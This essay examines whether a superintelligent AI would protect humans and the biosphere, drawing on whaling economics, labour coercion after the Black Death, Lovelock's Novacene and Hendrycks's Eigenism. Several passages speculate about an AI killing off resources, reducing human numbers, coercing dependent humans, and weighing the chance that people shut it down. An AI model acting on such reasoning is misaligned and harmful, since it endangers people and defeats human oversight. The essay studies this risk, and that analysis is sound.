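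The journalist Jeremy Cherfas, who reported on the meetings of the International Whaling Commission, could not understand why whalers had nearly destroyed their own source of income until Clark's papers convinced him that it was rational, because money in the bank grows faster than whale populations. That may be part of the explanation, but whalers competing for whales that nobody owned would have behaved in much the same way at any interest rate. AI agents that share a fish stock can face the same problem. Clark's result does show that even a single far-sighted owner might not have saved the whales.

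### When extinction stops paying

Whales cost more to catch as they become rarer, because a ship may search for weeks to find one of the last few. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, makes this point against a model in which slow-growing species naturally end up extinct. He assumes that each worker catches less as the animals become rarer, and almost nothing when hardly any are left, so the cost of a catch rises without limit and eventually exceeds the price. Suppose a whale sells for 1, and catching one costs 2,000 divided by the number left. With 20,000 whales in the sea, a catch costs 0.10, but with 2,000 it costs 1, so the owner stops there. If the price rose to 2, the owner would continue until only 1,000 were left, so in this case a greater need for whales would leave fewer of them.

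Sinn allows two exceptions. Animals that herd together, such as the Peruvian anchovy, can stay cheap to catch until none are left. And some species need a minimum population to keep breeding. If the whales in the example needed 3,000, they would die out even though nobody would bother to hunt the last 2,000.

Whether extinction pays the owner also depends on how many animals there are at the start. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The optimal extinction of a renewable natural resource*, drop the assumption that profit rises in proportion to the catch. This is more realistic, because selling 100,000 whales in one season would make the price collapse. They find that when the interest rate exceeds the stock's growth rate, extinction is best for the owner only if the stock is already small, while a large stock may be worth harvesting forever.

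This offers little protection to a species that people have already hunted heavily. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, looks at stocks just above the minimum they need to survive. They grow so slowly at first that the owner would wait a very long time for a worthwhile catch, so killing them all can be more profitable, even when interest rates are low and the last animals are very expensive to catch. She points out that competition between hunters could have reduced the stock to this level. A single owner who wanted only profit might then kill the remaining animals.

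Cropper also assumes that the resource "is not essential for survival", which is a large assumption when the question is about dependence. If the owner would die without whales, no amount of money could make up for losing the last one. Clark's owner can sell the whales and live well on the interest because money buys equally good substitutes. Clark's result therefore applies to someone who needs whales for income, not to a being that needs something no other investment could supply.

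Economists still disagree about how often real fisheries meet Clark's conditions. In *The Economics of Overexploitation Revisited* (2007), Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton claimed to have evidence that the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch, and that extinction would not pay even at high interest rates. In their model, the catch depends on effort raised to a power α and stock size raised to a power β. Clark and his colleagues replied that in this model extinction never pays if α + β is more than 1, but can pay at some prices, costs and interest rates if α + β is 1 or less. For one fishery, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton's own estimates added up to exactly 1. Munro and Sumaila, who describe the debate as unfinished, recount this exchange from Clark's side, as Munro was his co-author.

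*Optimal exploitation of renewable resources under uncertainty and the extinction of species* (Mitra and Roy, 2006) studies stocks that randomly have good and bad years. Whether destroying such a stock pays its owner depends on how its growth compares with interest, how bad the bad years are, and how much the owner minds a poor harvest.

In at least one case, a single owner might have helped. *Saving the whales* (2004) examines whether rules designed only to maximise the profits of the early Dutch whaling industry could have saved the bowhead whales of the eastern Arctic, which whalers wiped out. Under assumptions that economists commonly make about fisheries, such rules could have saved the whales, and the whalers would also have earned more. But the paper then questions those assumptions.

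### How patient a superintelligence would be

The discount rate δ in Clark's rule is the return the owner could earn elsewhere. It has little to do with how long the owner lives, so a being that expected to live for a million years would not necessarily have a rate close to zero. Suppose a superintelligence is perfectly patient and can build factories that double in number every five years, a return of about 15 per cent a year. It would waste resources by leaving them in something that grew at 5 per cent. Its patience would make it more eager to invest early, since early investments have the longest time to compound.

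Such a boom would end once the AI ran short of matter and energy to build with. Its returns would then fall, perhaps below the growth rate of a whale population or a forest. This would give it a good reason to conserve whatever was left, but it might already have used up a good deal. The AI would also discount the future if it thought that people or another AI might shut it down. A 3 per cent perceived chance of this each year would add about 3 percentage points to its discount rate.

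Even a completely patient AI would keep the whales only while it had no better use for the ocean. Suppose it could earn 2,000 a year from the water once the whales were gone. At 2 per cent interest, killing the whales and converting the ocean would be worth 100,000 + 100,000 = 200,000, compared with 122,500 for the best plan that keeps them. At 1 per cent it would be worth 300,000, compared with 180,000. The gap widens as the AI becomes more patient, because it gives more weight to future income, and the whales can never yield more than 1,250 a year, compared with 2,000 from the converted ocean.

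Clark's model fits whaling better than coffee growing or employment, because a whaler is paid for dead whales, while a coffee grower needs living bees and an employer needs living workers. If an AI depended on human labour, killing the workers would end the supply and leave the AI little to sell. The model better fits an AI's dependence on forests and oceans, since the AI could use up their materials or build on the space they occupy.

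### Whale oil and its substitutes

Jones, who has written about the American whaling industry, told the Illinois News Bureau that generations of people thought they could not live without whale oil. They burned it in lamps and greased machines with it. Oil from the heads of sperm whales gave the brightest light and cost the most, so it went mainly to lighthouses, street lamps and a few wealthy homes.

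Messinger and Trembath's *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* shows that other substitutes for whale oil came before kerosene, which is usually credited with ending this trade. By the 1850s, the American market for gas made from coal was about a quarter the size of the market for whale and fish oils. American lighthouses switched from sperm oil to lard oil in 1862. The catch of sperm whales had been falling for about two decades when kerosene lamps arrived.

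But people had other uses for whales. They made corsets from baleen, the plates through which some whales filter their food, until spring steel replaced it in 1907. In the twentieth century they put whale oil in margarine, cosmetics, paint and lubricants. Resilience's *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (2020) argues that fossil fuels made matters worse for whales by powering the ships that hunted them. Messinger and Trembath accept this, and say the yearly catch of sperm whales eventually peaked at about three times its nineteenth-century high. Petroleum had replaced whale oil in lamps, but it also made whales much cheaper to catch for other uses.

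Clapham, Robert Rocha and Yulia Ivashchenko made the first full count of whales killed by industrial whaling in the 20th century, which Clapham describes in *New paper on global whaling totals*. Industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, about 2.05 million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. The total includes 874,068 fin whales and 761,523 sperm whales. Soviet ships killed 534,204 whales and never reported 178,811 of them to the International Whaling Commission. Rocha told Scientific American (*World's Whaling Slaughter Tallied at 3 Million*) that the true number must be higher, since some wounded whales escaped and died later.

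Sailing ships killed around 300,000 sperm whales from the early 1700s to the end of the 1800s. Twentieth-century whalers killed that many in just over 60 years, and the same number again in the next decade. By some estimates, about a third of the original population survived, so a University of Michigan case study may overstate the decline in describing sperm whales as facing extinction by the 1960s. Blue whales fared far worse, and in the Southern Ocean their numbers fell by more than 99 per cent.

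When one species became scarce, whalers moved on to another, so depending on whales gave them little reason to protect any particular species. Having other species to hunt also weakened the protection that Sinn describes. Nobody would fit out a ship to look for the last few blue whales, but a crew already hunting fin whales could shoot any blue whale it met at little extra cost.

### Did people care more once they needed whales less?

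Governments set up the whaling commission in 1946 to limit the hunt, but catches rose steeply afterwards. The United States passed laws protecting marine mammals in 1972 and endangered species in 1973. In 1982 the commission agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling, which began in 1986. Japan, Norway, Iceland, Peru and the Soviet Union resisted it.

Several of the countries that still made money from whaling resisted efforts to protect whales, and Iceland announced in December 1991 that it would leave the commission. The governments that pressed for a ban had much less to lose from one. If needing something led people to care about it, we would expect the whaling countries to have been the most eager to protect whales.

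Messinger and Trembath think that substitutes made the ban possible. They write for the Breakthrough Institute, which has long argued that better technology spares nature, but they have evidence from the time. At a 1971 lubricant industry meeting, one speaker reported that replacements for sperm oil matched its properties and price, and that most were already in industrial use. Another participant thought that few had all of its qualities. The economics journalist Ed Conway argues that the bans came first and forced industry to find alternatives. The dates don't quite rule this out, because companies that expect a ban have a reason to look for substitutes early.

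So the timing fits two explanations. People may have come to care more about whales, or they may have cared just as much before and acted only once whale oil was easier to give up. A voter in 1930 might have cared about whales but cared more about cheap margarine. Whales had also become rare by the 1970s, which could have made people value them more whether or not they still needed the oil.

In either case, many supporters of the ban seem to have wanted whales to survive for reasons unrelated to needing them. They had other oils, and most of them would never have any use for a live whale in the Southern Ocean. Munro and Sumaila note that this kind of value, called existence value, has entered national laws and the international treaty on trade in endangered species. It can also change the result of Clark's model, where a manager acting for the whole of society may stop the killing even if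 the last animals are cheap to catch. A private owner would usually ignore existence value because most of the benefit goes to other people.

Some people still depend on whales, but now as a tourist attraction. Tour operators need living whales, which gives coastal towns a reason to protect them. According to Harvard Magazine's *Endangered Species Economics* (2011), tourists around the world spent about $2.1 billion to see whales and their relatives, and trips to the Stellwagen marine sanctuary off Massachusetts brought in more than $125 million in 2008. But the business exists because people already find whales wonderful. The biologist Roger Payne thinks it essential that visitors "become awestruck by whales", since he expects whale watchers rather than scientists to decide the animals' fate. Some tourists no doubt care more about a good day out than about the whales, and tour operators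 don't depend on whales that stay far from land.

It is therefore possible to care about other living things without needing them, which is the most hopeful part of this history for humans facing an AI that could do without them. But the people who campaigned for whales could already feel sympathy for an animal, and an AI might not be able to. Whales also benefited from no longer being useful in a way that horses had not. People fed and bred horses to use them but had to kill whales to use them, so whales could recover if people left them alone. Humans could not count on an AI to leave them alone if it had another use for their land.

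## Forced labour, where needing people led to coercing them

Unlike whales and horses, human workers can bargain with the people who use them, because they know roughly what they are worth to an employer and can ask for more or refuse to work. People have sometimes gained more than animals from being needed. But for most of human history, according to *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011), employers got most of their workers by force or the threat of it. *Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) cites an International Labour Organization estimate that at least 27.6 million people were still in forced labour in 2021.

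### Domar's hypothesis

The economist Evsey Domar wanted to know why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, had become serfs a century later. His 1970 paper, *The Causes of Slavery*, revived an old idea that slavery and serfdom arise where land is plentiful and people are scarce.

Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on land that nobody else wants. No landowner can hire them for less than 100 sacks. If his land is no better than theirs, they will grow only 100 sacks on it, leaving him nothing to live on. A government can help him by giving all the land to landowners. But as long as peasants may change masters, landowners will bid against one another for workers until the peasants get nearly the whole crop. A landowner can keep most of it only if the government also stops the peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that a society can combine any two of free land, free peasants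 and landowners who do no work, but never all three.

The Russian government was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers in land, which was worth little to them without peasants to work it. Peasants were leaving the centre of the country for better soil that Moscow had conquered along the Volga. Landowners competed fiercely for those who stayed, until the government took away the peasants' right to move. Domar didn't think a scarcity of labour alone produces serfdom. In the American North, where no government bound farmers to a master, plentiful land led to family farms.

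Domar also explained why an owner might keep slaves even if free people work better. Suppose a free worker produces 100 a year and costs 60 in wages, while a slave produces 80 and costs 30 to keep. The country loses 20 a year through slavery, but the owner makes 50 from the slave and would make only 40 from the free worker. If the population then grows, land runs short and hungry people will work for 35, a free worker with the same output brings the owner 65, and he no longer has any reason to own people. Domar wrote that the peasants then become free "provided they stay poor". Barnett's view is similar, that an AI with no need for humans would have less reason to harm them, but Domar's peasants are still poor once they are free, so such freedom might be worth little.

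### Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model

When workers are scarce, they are worth more to their employer, but other employers will also pay more to get them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a model to find out which effect matters more. It starts with an employer who has already found a worker.

1. The employer chooses an amount of force, g. This covers guards, confiscated papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes leaving costly. He also offers a contract, which sets her pay if the harvest is good and her punishment if it is bad.
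2. The worker accepts or runs away. If she runs, she ends up with ū − g, where ū is what she can get elsewhere and g is the harm she suffers in leaving.
3. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort, a, is the chance of a good harvest, and more effort costs her more.

The employer only has to make his contract as good as running away, so each extra unit of force lets him cut her pay by one unit. But he pays her only after a good harvest. If force cuts her pay by 10 and half the harvests are good, it saves him 5 a year on average. If nine harvests in ten are good, it saves him 9. He therefore uses more force when he wants more effort, and he keeps adding force until the last unit costs as much as it saves:

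ηχ′(g) = a

Here ηχ(g) is the cost of force, χ′ is the slope of χ, and η is higher where laws or institutions make coercion harder.

The employer wants more effort when a good harvest is worth more to him, and less when the worker has better alternatives. How much force he uses depends on the gap between the two. For example, suppose force g costs him g²/200 and effort a costs the worker 100 × (−a − ln(1 − a)), which rises without limit as a approaches 1. A plague raises the value of a good harvest from 120 to 160.

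| | Value of a good harvest | Worker's alternative | Chance of a good harvest | Force | Worker's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 120 | 0 | 50% | 50 | −50 |
| After, with nowhere better to go | 160 | 0 | 57% | 57 | −57 |
| After, with towns hiring | 160 | 60 | 46% | 46 | 14 |

The plague raises the value of a good harvest by 40 in both of the last two rows, but the worker gains only if the towns are hiring. The employer uses less force than before the plague only if the worker's alternative improves by more than 40. A smaller improvement can still help her. If her alternative rose to 20, he would increase the force to 54, but her welfare would improve from −50 to −34.

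Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a shortage of workers increases coercion across an economy if it directly raises the price of what workers produce by more than it directly raises what they can get elsewhere. What workers can get elsewhere also depends on how other employers behave, because a runaway may end up with another master. If half of all runaways do, each one-unit increase in the average force employers use lowers the value of running away by one unit.

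In this model, a worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because the employer gains more from her effort and so uses more force. Workers also have a reason to avoid skills that are useful only to their present master and to learn ones that would help them elsewhere. Being indispensable to someone who can stop you leaving may therefore make things worse, which qualifies Brynjolfsson's claim that indispensable people retain bargaining power.

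The model assumes that employers can use force and don't compete to attract the workers they coerce. It can't explain why a government permits this coercion, a question Domar also left to historians and political scientists.

### West and east after the Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 left employers desperate for workers. An ordinance of 1349 required workers to accept the pay customary before the plague. In the preamble, quoted in Slovaronline's *Labourers, Statute of*, the government complained that some people, seeing "the straits of the masters and the scarcity of servants", would work only for excessive wages. Anyone who stayed idle could go to prison, and so could anyone who gave alms to a beggar fit for work. The king also asked the bishops to make chaplains serve for their old salaries, in a letter at the end of Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *Ordinance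 of Laborers, 1349*.

Workers could not refuse to work altogether, but according to the newsletter Age of Invention, they soon got round the law by taking a job for a day or a week and leaving as soon as someone offered more. In 1351, Parliament therefore forbade them to leave home for better-paid work at harvest time. The statute, reproduced in UMSL's *The Statute of Labourers, 1351*, also required ploughmen, shepherds and other servants to hire themselves out by the year or another usual term, not by the day. It limited haymakers to a penny a day, and reapers to twopence in the first week of August and threepence in the second.

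These laws may have held wages down for a time. The economic historian Gregory Clark finds that real farm wages in England did not rise much until the 1370s, but by the fifteenth century they averaged about 64 per cent more than before the plague. Serfdom did not come back, and Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain why. He suggested that landowners could not unite behind a ban on moving because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. He dropped another explanation, that a switch to sheep, which need few workers, had made serfs unnecessary, because legal exports of English wool fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400.

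Serfdom declined in western Europe between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries, while a "second serfdom" arose in the east in the later fifteenth and sixteenth, according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto. Macmillan's *The Return of Serfdom in the East*, a textbook account, says that eastern lords responded to the labour shortages of the Black Death by restricting their peasants' right to move.

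The Black Death can't fully explain the second serfdom, because the second serfdom began about a century later. *Labour and Forced Labour in Early Modern History (ca. 1500–1800)* adds that the plague had less economic and social effect on the less urban east. Raster says Domar blamed the Black Death for eastern serfdom, but Domar's own paper attributes serfdom in Russia to later wars and migration.

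*Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2017) recounts how historians have disagreed for decades about the causes of serfdom. Michael Postan thought that labour shortages weakened serfdom in England because peasants could move to vacant farms or find work in towns. Marian Małowist found that even in eastern Europe, lords in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries made concessions to peasants when people were scarce. Robert Brenner objected that similar shortages had ended serfdom in some countries and strengthened it in others. He concluded that the outcome depended on the struggle between classes and that the supply of land and labour did not explain it.

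Acemoglu and Wolitzky can account for both outcomes. They suggest that western workers had better alternatives after the plague, while eastern towns were few and weak, and western buyers wanted eastern farm goods. This is plausible, but a model that fits opposite outcomes is hard to test without measuring coercion and labour supply in the same place.

Klein and Ogilvie studied Bohemia using a tax register from 1757 that covers 11,349 serf villages under the same laws. Landlords demanded forced labour in 84 per cent of them, and demanded more where there was more land per worker, though the effect was modest. Because the register describes only one moment, we can't rule out that harsh landlords made labour scarce by driving people away.

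Raster's study of Estonia deals with this problem by looking at the effects of plagues, which landlords did not cause. The plague of 1710–12 killed an estimated 57 per cent of Estonia's people, and neighbouring manors often had very different death rates for no apparent reason. Contracts between lords and serfs recorded how many days of labour each household owed. In 1732 the average was 27.5 days a week per haken (about six hectares of good land), so a household with half a haken owed almost 14 days a week and had to send more than one worker.

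Lords demanded more labour from the survivors where more people had died or left. Where population loss was one standard deviation above the average, they demanded about 2.2 more days of labour a week per haken. Another of Raster's estimates, based on recorded plague deaths, is larger but much less precise. By either estimate, population loss explains only a small part of the differences between manors. Estonian serfs also had few alternatives, because the Baltic German nobles who owned most manors controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways.

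So labour shortages probably did increase coercion in Bohemia and Estonia. This doesn't refute Brenner's claim about differences between countries, because both studies compare places where landlords already had the power to coerce.

### Workers who could refuse

Being needed has also helped workers a great deal, as in the well-documented case of the English labourers. Their higher wages did not come from employers' concern for them. The statute of 1351 opens with a complaint about "the malice of servants" (Internet History Sourcebooks Project, *Statute of Laborers, 1351*), and the government fixed the punishments before most workers had gained anything. Employers' need for workers was not enough either, since Estonian lords needed their serfs just as badly after 1712 and made them work more. The English labourers could also leave one farmer for another, which the Estonian serfs mostly could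 not do.

But the power to refuse is not enough either. By 1300, England had a growing number of landless people, so a farmer could easily replace a labourer who turned down his terms. Workers gained after the plague because employers needed them and could not keep them from leaving.

Later workers used organised strikes to win better pay, shorter hours and legal rights, sometimes including the right to vote. In April 1893 Belgium's parliament refused to give all men the vote, and the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. About a week later, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, though some men, such as the better educated, got one or two more. Many members had opposed the reform only days before, so they probably didn't pass it out of sudden concern for workers. They may have feared an uprising as much as the loss of production, but workers could bring about either, and that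 leverage is the most valuable thing that being needed can give.

In Estonia, concern for workers achieved much less when it wasn't backed by leverage. The country's Swedish rulers found serfdom appalling and tried to abolish it in the seventeenth century, but the nobles blocked them. The Swedish crown also took over many manors, mainly because it needed money, but the serfs on them were no better off. The nobles abolished serfdom between 1816 and 1819, after serf revolts and under some influence from Enlightenment ideas, but they kept demanding forced labour for another thirty years or more. The former serfs did gain the right to move, and those who used it chose manors that demanded, on average, 2.28 fewer days of labour a week per haken.

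Workers get leverage from being able to leave, so the more employers need workers, the more reason employers have to stop them leaving. England's Parliament tried to do this in 1351 and largely failed, partly because farmers kept outbidding one another for workers. Humans under a single superintelligence might have only one possible employer, with no one to outbid it. They could still refuse to work, but only for as long as they could live without whatever the superintelligence controlled.

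## Lovelock's claim that intelligent machines will need a living planet

In his 2019 book *Novacene*, James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, argued that intelligent machines would need people and other living things to keep the planet cool. In the 1970s he and the biologist Lynn Margulis had proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that life and its surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. Lovelock thought electronic beings would depend on this system too.

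Lovelock called these beings cyborgs, though they would be wholly artificial. They would design themselves and think about 10,000 times faster than people. An extract from the book in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019) gives the fullest statement of his argument. The sun is slowly getting hotter, and an overheated Earth would be as deadly to cyborgs as to us. Living things keep the planet cool, so cyborgs would join us in protecting life out of self-interest, and would be eager to keep humans as collaborators. Lovelock thought this made a war between humans and machines highly unlikely.

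This argument is better than Butler's in one respect. Butler's machines needed people only until they could reproduce by themselves, but Lovelock's cyborgs would share a danger with us however clever they became.

### How living things cool the Earth

The sun gives out about 20 per cent more heat than it did 3.5 billion years ago. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a sceptical review in the London Review of Books, reports that Lovelock thought this should have raised the Earth's surface to 50°C and sterilised it. He credited life with preventing this, mainly by removing carbon dioxide from the air. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock describes how tiny marine organisms lock up carbon in their shells, which build up into chalk. Carbon dioxide fell as low as 180 parts per million 18,000 years ago, compared with about 400 when he was writing. Cooler air also holds less water vapour,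 another greenhouse gas.

Plants also cool their surroundings more directly. Lovelock told the journalist Bryan Appleyard, who helped him finish the book, to compare a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which cools itself by evaporating water.

Lovelock thought that electronic life could in theory survive perhaps 200°C, but that the Earth would become impossible for any kind of life at around 50°C, or 47°C in *Gaia's Fever*. Once the ocean surface reached the 40s, water vapour would trap so much heat that the warming would sustain itself, and the oceans might eventually become a steam that dissolves rock. The 50°C limit is close to the limit for flesh. In the 1940s, when Lovelock and a colleague burned their own skin to test how much heat it could take, a copper rod at 50°C burned them in a minute.

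These figures are only rough, and *Novacene* contains no references. Many scientists also doubt the bolder forms of the Gaia hypothesis. Andrew Watson, who worked with Lovelock on a well-known computer model of it, later distanced himself from the claim that any planet with life will regulate its own climate. But the argument about cyborgs requires only that life on Earth helps to cool the planet, which few scientists would dispute.

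### What the cyborgs would actually need

Lovelock put the Earth's average temperature at about 15°C and thought it very unlikely to approach 47°C in the imaginable future. He worried more that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could kill so much life that too little would be left to remove carbon dioxide. A planet that was already warm would have less margin for further warming.

This is a sensible reason for cyborgs to want a cool planet, but they could tolerate far more warming than we could. Lovelock thought the Earth could probably withstand a rise of 5 or even 10 degrees if no such accident followed. A rise of 10 degrees would be catastrophic for people, but an AI with some other protection against accidents might not mind it.

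Cooling the planet also depends on some living things much more than others. Forests and marine algae do a great deal of it, while tigers and orchids do very little. Asked in BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock* why cyborgs would need humans, Lovelock talked first about plants, which have to be there to capture sunlight. He said that humans contribute more through intelligence than through metabolism, but intelligence is what the cyborgs would have most of. According to the London Review of Books, it is "not at all clear" that humans are necessary for controlling the climate.

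Humans may even make it harder to keep the planet cool. In Powell's interview *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Lovelock agreed that people are heating the planet and said that part of the problem is that there are too many of us. An AI that believed this and wanted only a cool planet would have a reason to protect algae and to reduce the number of people.

Even the creatures the cyborgs needed might not live well. Lovelock told Appleyard that humans would be "maintained, tolerated because of the useful things we do". Trees evaporate water whether or not the animals living in them are thriving.

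People would have little leverage over the cyborgs, and algae would have none. People could threaten to burn more fuel, but the heat would harm them long before it harmed the machines. Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, wrote that "Gaia will keep the peace", and a war that wrecked the biosphere would hurt both sides. But a superintelligence might be able to defeat people without damaging it much.

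### Mirrors, refrigerators and outer space

Lovelock called organic life "the available mechanism" for keeping the Earth cool, but he knew of others. Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports that the cyborgs might cover large areas of the Earth's surface with mirrors. Daisyworld, the model Lovelock built with Watson, shows why this could work. On an imaginary planet whose sun is getting hotter, black daisies absorb heat and do well while it is cold. As the planet warms, white daisies spread and reflect sunlight, so the temperature stays fairly steady. The white daisies cool the planet because of their color, so white paint would cool it too.

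Lovelock's figure for the sun's brightening, 20 per cent in 3.5 billion years, works out at about 0.6 per cent every 100 million years. The Earth presents a disc of about 127 million square kilometres to the sun, so if the cyborgs put mirrors in space, they would have to add roughly 7,000 square metres of shade, about the area of a football pitch, to cancel one year's brightening. In practice they would need several pitches a year, because part of the shadow would miss the Earth and the sun is brightening faster than it used to. They would also have to replace worn mirrors, but the task still seems manageable for a superintelligence.

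Carbon dioxide is a more urgent problem. By the usual estimate, doubling the amount in the air traps an extra 3.7 watts per square metre, while the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Cancelling the extra heat would mean blocking about 1.5 per cent of sunlight. That would take at least 2 million square kilometres of shade, an area the size of Mexico, which nobody could build today.

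The cyborgs could remove carbon dioxide instead. Life has already done much of its work of cooling the Earth by burying carbon in chalk and limestone, where it would stay for a very long time even if the organisms that buried it died out. The cyborgs would then mainly have to remove what volcanoes add, which geologists usually put at less than half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around 1 per cent of what people emit. But if forests died quickly, their wood and soil would release a great deal of carbon, so an AI that wanted a cool planet would at least have a reason to clear them slowly.

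The cyborgs might not need to cool the whole planet, either. To move heat Q out of a room at temperature T₁ into warmer air at T₂, a refrigerator must do work of at least

W = Q(T₂ − T₁)/T₁

with temperatures in kelvin. Keeping computers at 25°C when it is 45°C outside would therefore take at least 6.7 units of work for every 100 units of heat removed (20/298). Real refrigerators use several times as much, but many machines could afford that. This would not save them from a runaway greenhouse, but it would let them live through warming that killed many people.

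The machines could also leave Earth. In space, hardware can lose heat only by radiating it, and a hot surface radiates much more than a cool one. At 50°C, an ideal flat panel radiating from both sides would need an area of about 0.8 square kilometres to shed a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. At 200°C, the higher of Lovelock's two limits, it would need less than 0.2 square kilometres. Hardware that could stand 200°C would therefore be easier to cool in space than hardware limited to 50°C, and there would be no ocean for the heat to boil.

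All these substitutes would take resources, whereas forests and algae spread and repair themselves without help from the cyborgs. This is probably the best point in Lovelock's favour, and it might lead the cyborgs to preserve the biosphere for a long time. But living things take up space. A crop typically stores about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on it, while a good solar panel turns more than 20 per cent into electricity. A machine that ran on electricity would give up a lot of power by leaving a field to plants instead of covering it with solar panels.

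### How long Lovelock expected it to last

Lovelock wrote that the cyborgs would need the organic world "initially at least". In the longer term, he thought they might question whether to stay on Earth, where oxygen is a nuisance to them and there is far too much water. He suggested they might move to Mars, though he told BBC Science Focus that nowhere in the solar system would be better than Earth.

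If the machines stayed on Earth, they might rebuild it. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene* points to a passage on whether electronic light collectors could replace photosynthesis, a change that would reduce the oxygen in the air. Lovelock expected organic Gaia to die eventually, and he imagined that the cyborgs would grieve for humans no more than we grieve for our ancestor species.

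He also told Powell that the time left before the sun overheats the Earth would seem an eternity to beings who think so fast, and that they might not worry about it. If he was right, the sun's slow warming would give them little reason to protect anything now, even though it is the only permanent source of their need for a living planet.

So Lovelock predicted a period of peace, probably followed by the end of organic life. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* conveys the peace better than the end of organic life, though it mentions that humans may end up as pets.

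Lovelock had another reason for optimism, which he didn't clearly separate from the first. He thought cyborgs would see us much as we see plants, and might exhibit live humans the way Kew Gardens exhibits plants to Londoners. People like plants, he told BBC Science Focus, and he saw no reason why cyborgs shouldn't relate to us in a similar way. This reason depends on cyborgs liking us rather than needing us, so it could still hold if they found a better way to cool the planet. But a botanical garden needs only a few specimens of each species, and people who enjoy Kew still buy food grown on cleared forest.

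### Other life as part of the AI's self

Someone might reply that all this treats the biosphere as a tool, when a wiser AI would see other living things as part of itself. We don't usually ask what use our own survival is to us. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, works out a version of this idea, mainly for humans and AIs. An eigenist agent tries to maximise

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is the wellbeing of each being i, and c(i) is its connectedness to the agent, from 0 to 1. Connectedness measures how much of the agent's identity, such as its memories, values and projects, that being also carries. A complete egoist gives itself a 1 and everyone else a 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone a 1. Hendrycks thinks that the right values lie in between.

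Information that many others carry adds little to a being's connectedness, because the carriers share the credit for it. In the simplest version, each piece of the identity is worth its size divided by the number of carriers. A being's connectedness is the total worth of the pieces it carries, divided by the size of the whole identity.

Suppose an AI's identity consists of 100 units of information. Thirty belong only to the AI, ten are memories it shares only with a woman called Maria, and sixty are general knowledge shared by a million people and AIs. Maria's connectedness to the AI is about (10/2)/100 = 0.05. A stranger who has only the general knowledge scores (60/1,000,000)/100 = 0.0000006. The AI would therefore care about Maria's wellbeing about 83,000 times as much as the stranger's.

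Hendrycks concludes that if many AIs had their own Marias, they would unite to prevent an attack on humanity, because it would be an attack on their extended selves. He also concludes that an AI that discarded humans once they became weak would damage its reputation, because other AIs would expect it to discard them too.

The way people treat their own bodies gives some reason to doubt that making a thing part of a self does much to protect it. People have worn hips replaced and see nothing wrong with it. We keep our livers mostly because of what they do, and a healthy person can give away a kidney because one is enough. Some people grieve for a lost leg even when they walk well on an artificial one, so the attachment is not always practical. But most of us would accept a better heart if our own were failing. An AI that thought of forests as its lungs might replace them for the same reason.

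Hendrycks has a good answer to this, because his formula counts only beings with wellbeing, and hips have none. Maria's wellbeing would matter to his AI directly, even if it never affected anything else the AI wanted. The AI would value her for her own sake because of her relation to it, much as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen allow. But this care comes from Hendrycks's including wellbeing in the formula, and doesn't follow from the AI's need for her.

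The formula also gives little reason to protect most of the biosphere, since algae presumably have no wellbeing and a whale shares no private history with a computer. Lovelock's argument does give a reason to protect algae, but it is hard to extend to Maria, whom Hendrycks's argument covers.

People without close ties to an AI are in a weak position too. Hendrycks argues that adding a vast number of barely happy AIs to a society would make things worse, because they would take a share of the general-knowledge credit from happier beings. If N existing members are joined by M newcomers, and a fraction g of the society's identity is general knowledge, the change is roughly

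M/(N + M) × g × (w_new − w_old)

The change is negative if the newcomers are less happy than the existing members and positive if they are happier. With a million people at a wellbeing of 10, nine million AIs at 20, and g = 0.6, the change is 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = +5.4. The argument against replacing people with miserable AIs therefore also supports adding happy ones, whose share of the credit would come from humans. People would keep little more than the weight their private ties gave them.

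Private ties may not be secure either. In an appendix, Hendrycks suggests extra protection for beings who hold a part of a shared identity that nobody could reconstruct, and he allows an agent to sacrifice parts it could easily recover. But he also urges people to archive their writings and relationship histories so that future societies can restore them. He says he doesn't want simulations to replace living people, yet a good enough archive of Maria would make her easier to replace.

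Reputation matters only if other AIs think of humans as partners. A farmer who sells his old horses for pet food doesn't usually lose his credit at the bank, because the banker doesn't expect the same treatment. Hendrycks replies that every AI will one day be obsolete and will want a rule against discarding the obsolete. But AIs could adopt a rule that protected only old AIs, which might take fewer resources. He accepts that reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent, and it would not deter a single superintelligence with no peers.

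### What would make either version work

Lovelock's argument would work if the machines had a lasting need that only a flourishing biosphere could meet. Curiosity might come closer to being such a need than cooling does. Lovelock thought that the final objective of intelligent life might be to turn the cosmos into information, and wild ecosystems keep producing things that nobody has recorded. An AI that wanted to go on learning from evolution would need more than a few specimens in a garden. But the argument would also require that the AI learn more from the living Earth than from simulations or anything else it could build on the same land. Even then, its curiosity might not favor a flourishing biosphere, because it might find a plague as interesting as a healthy herd.

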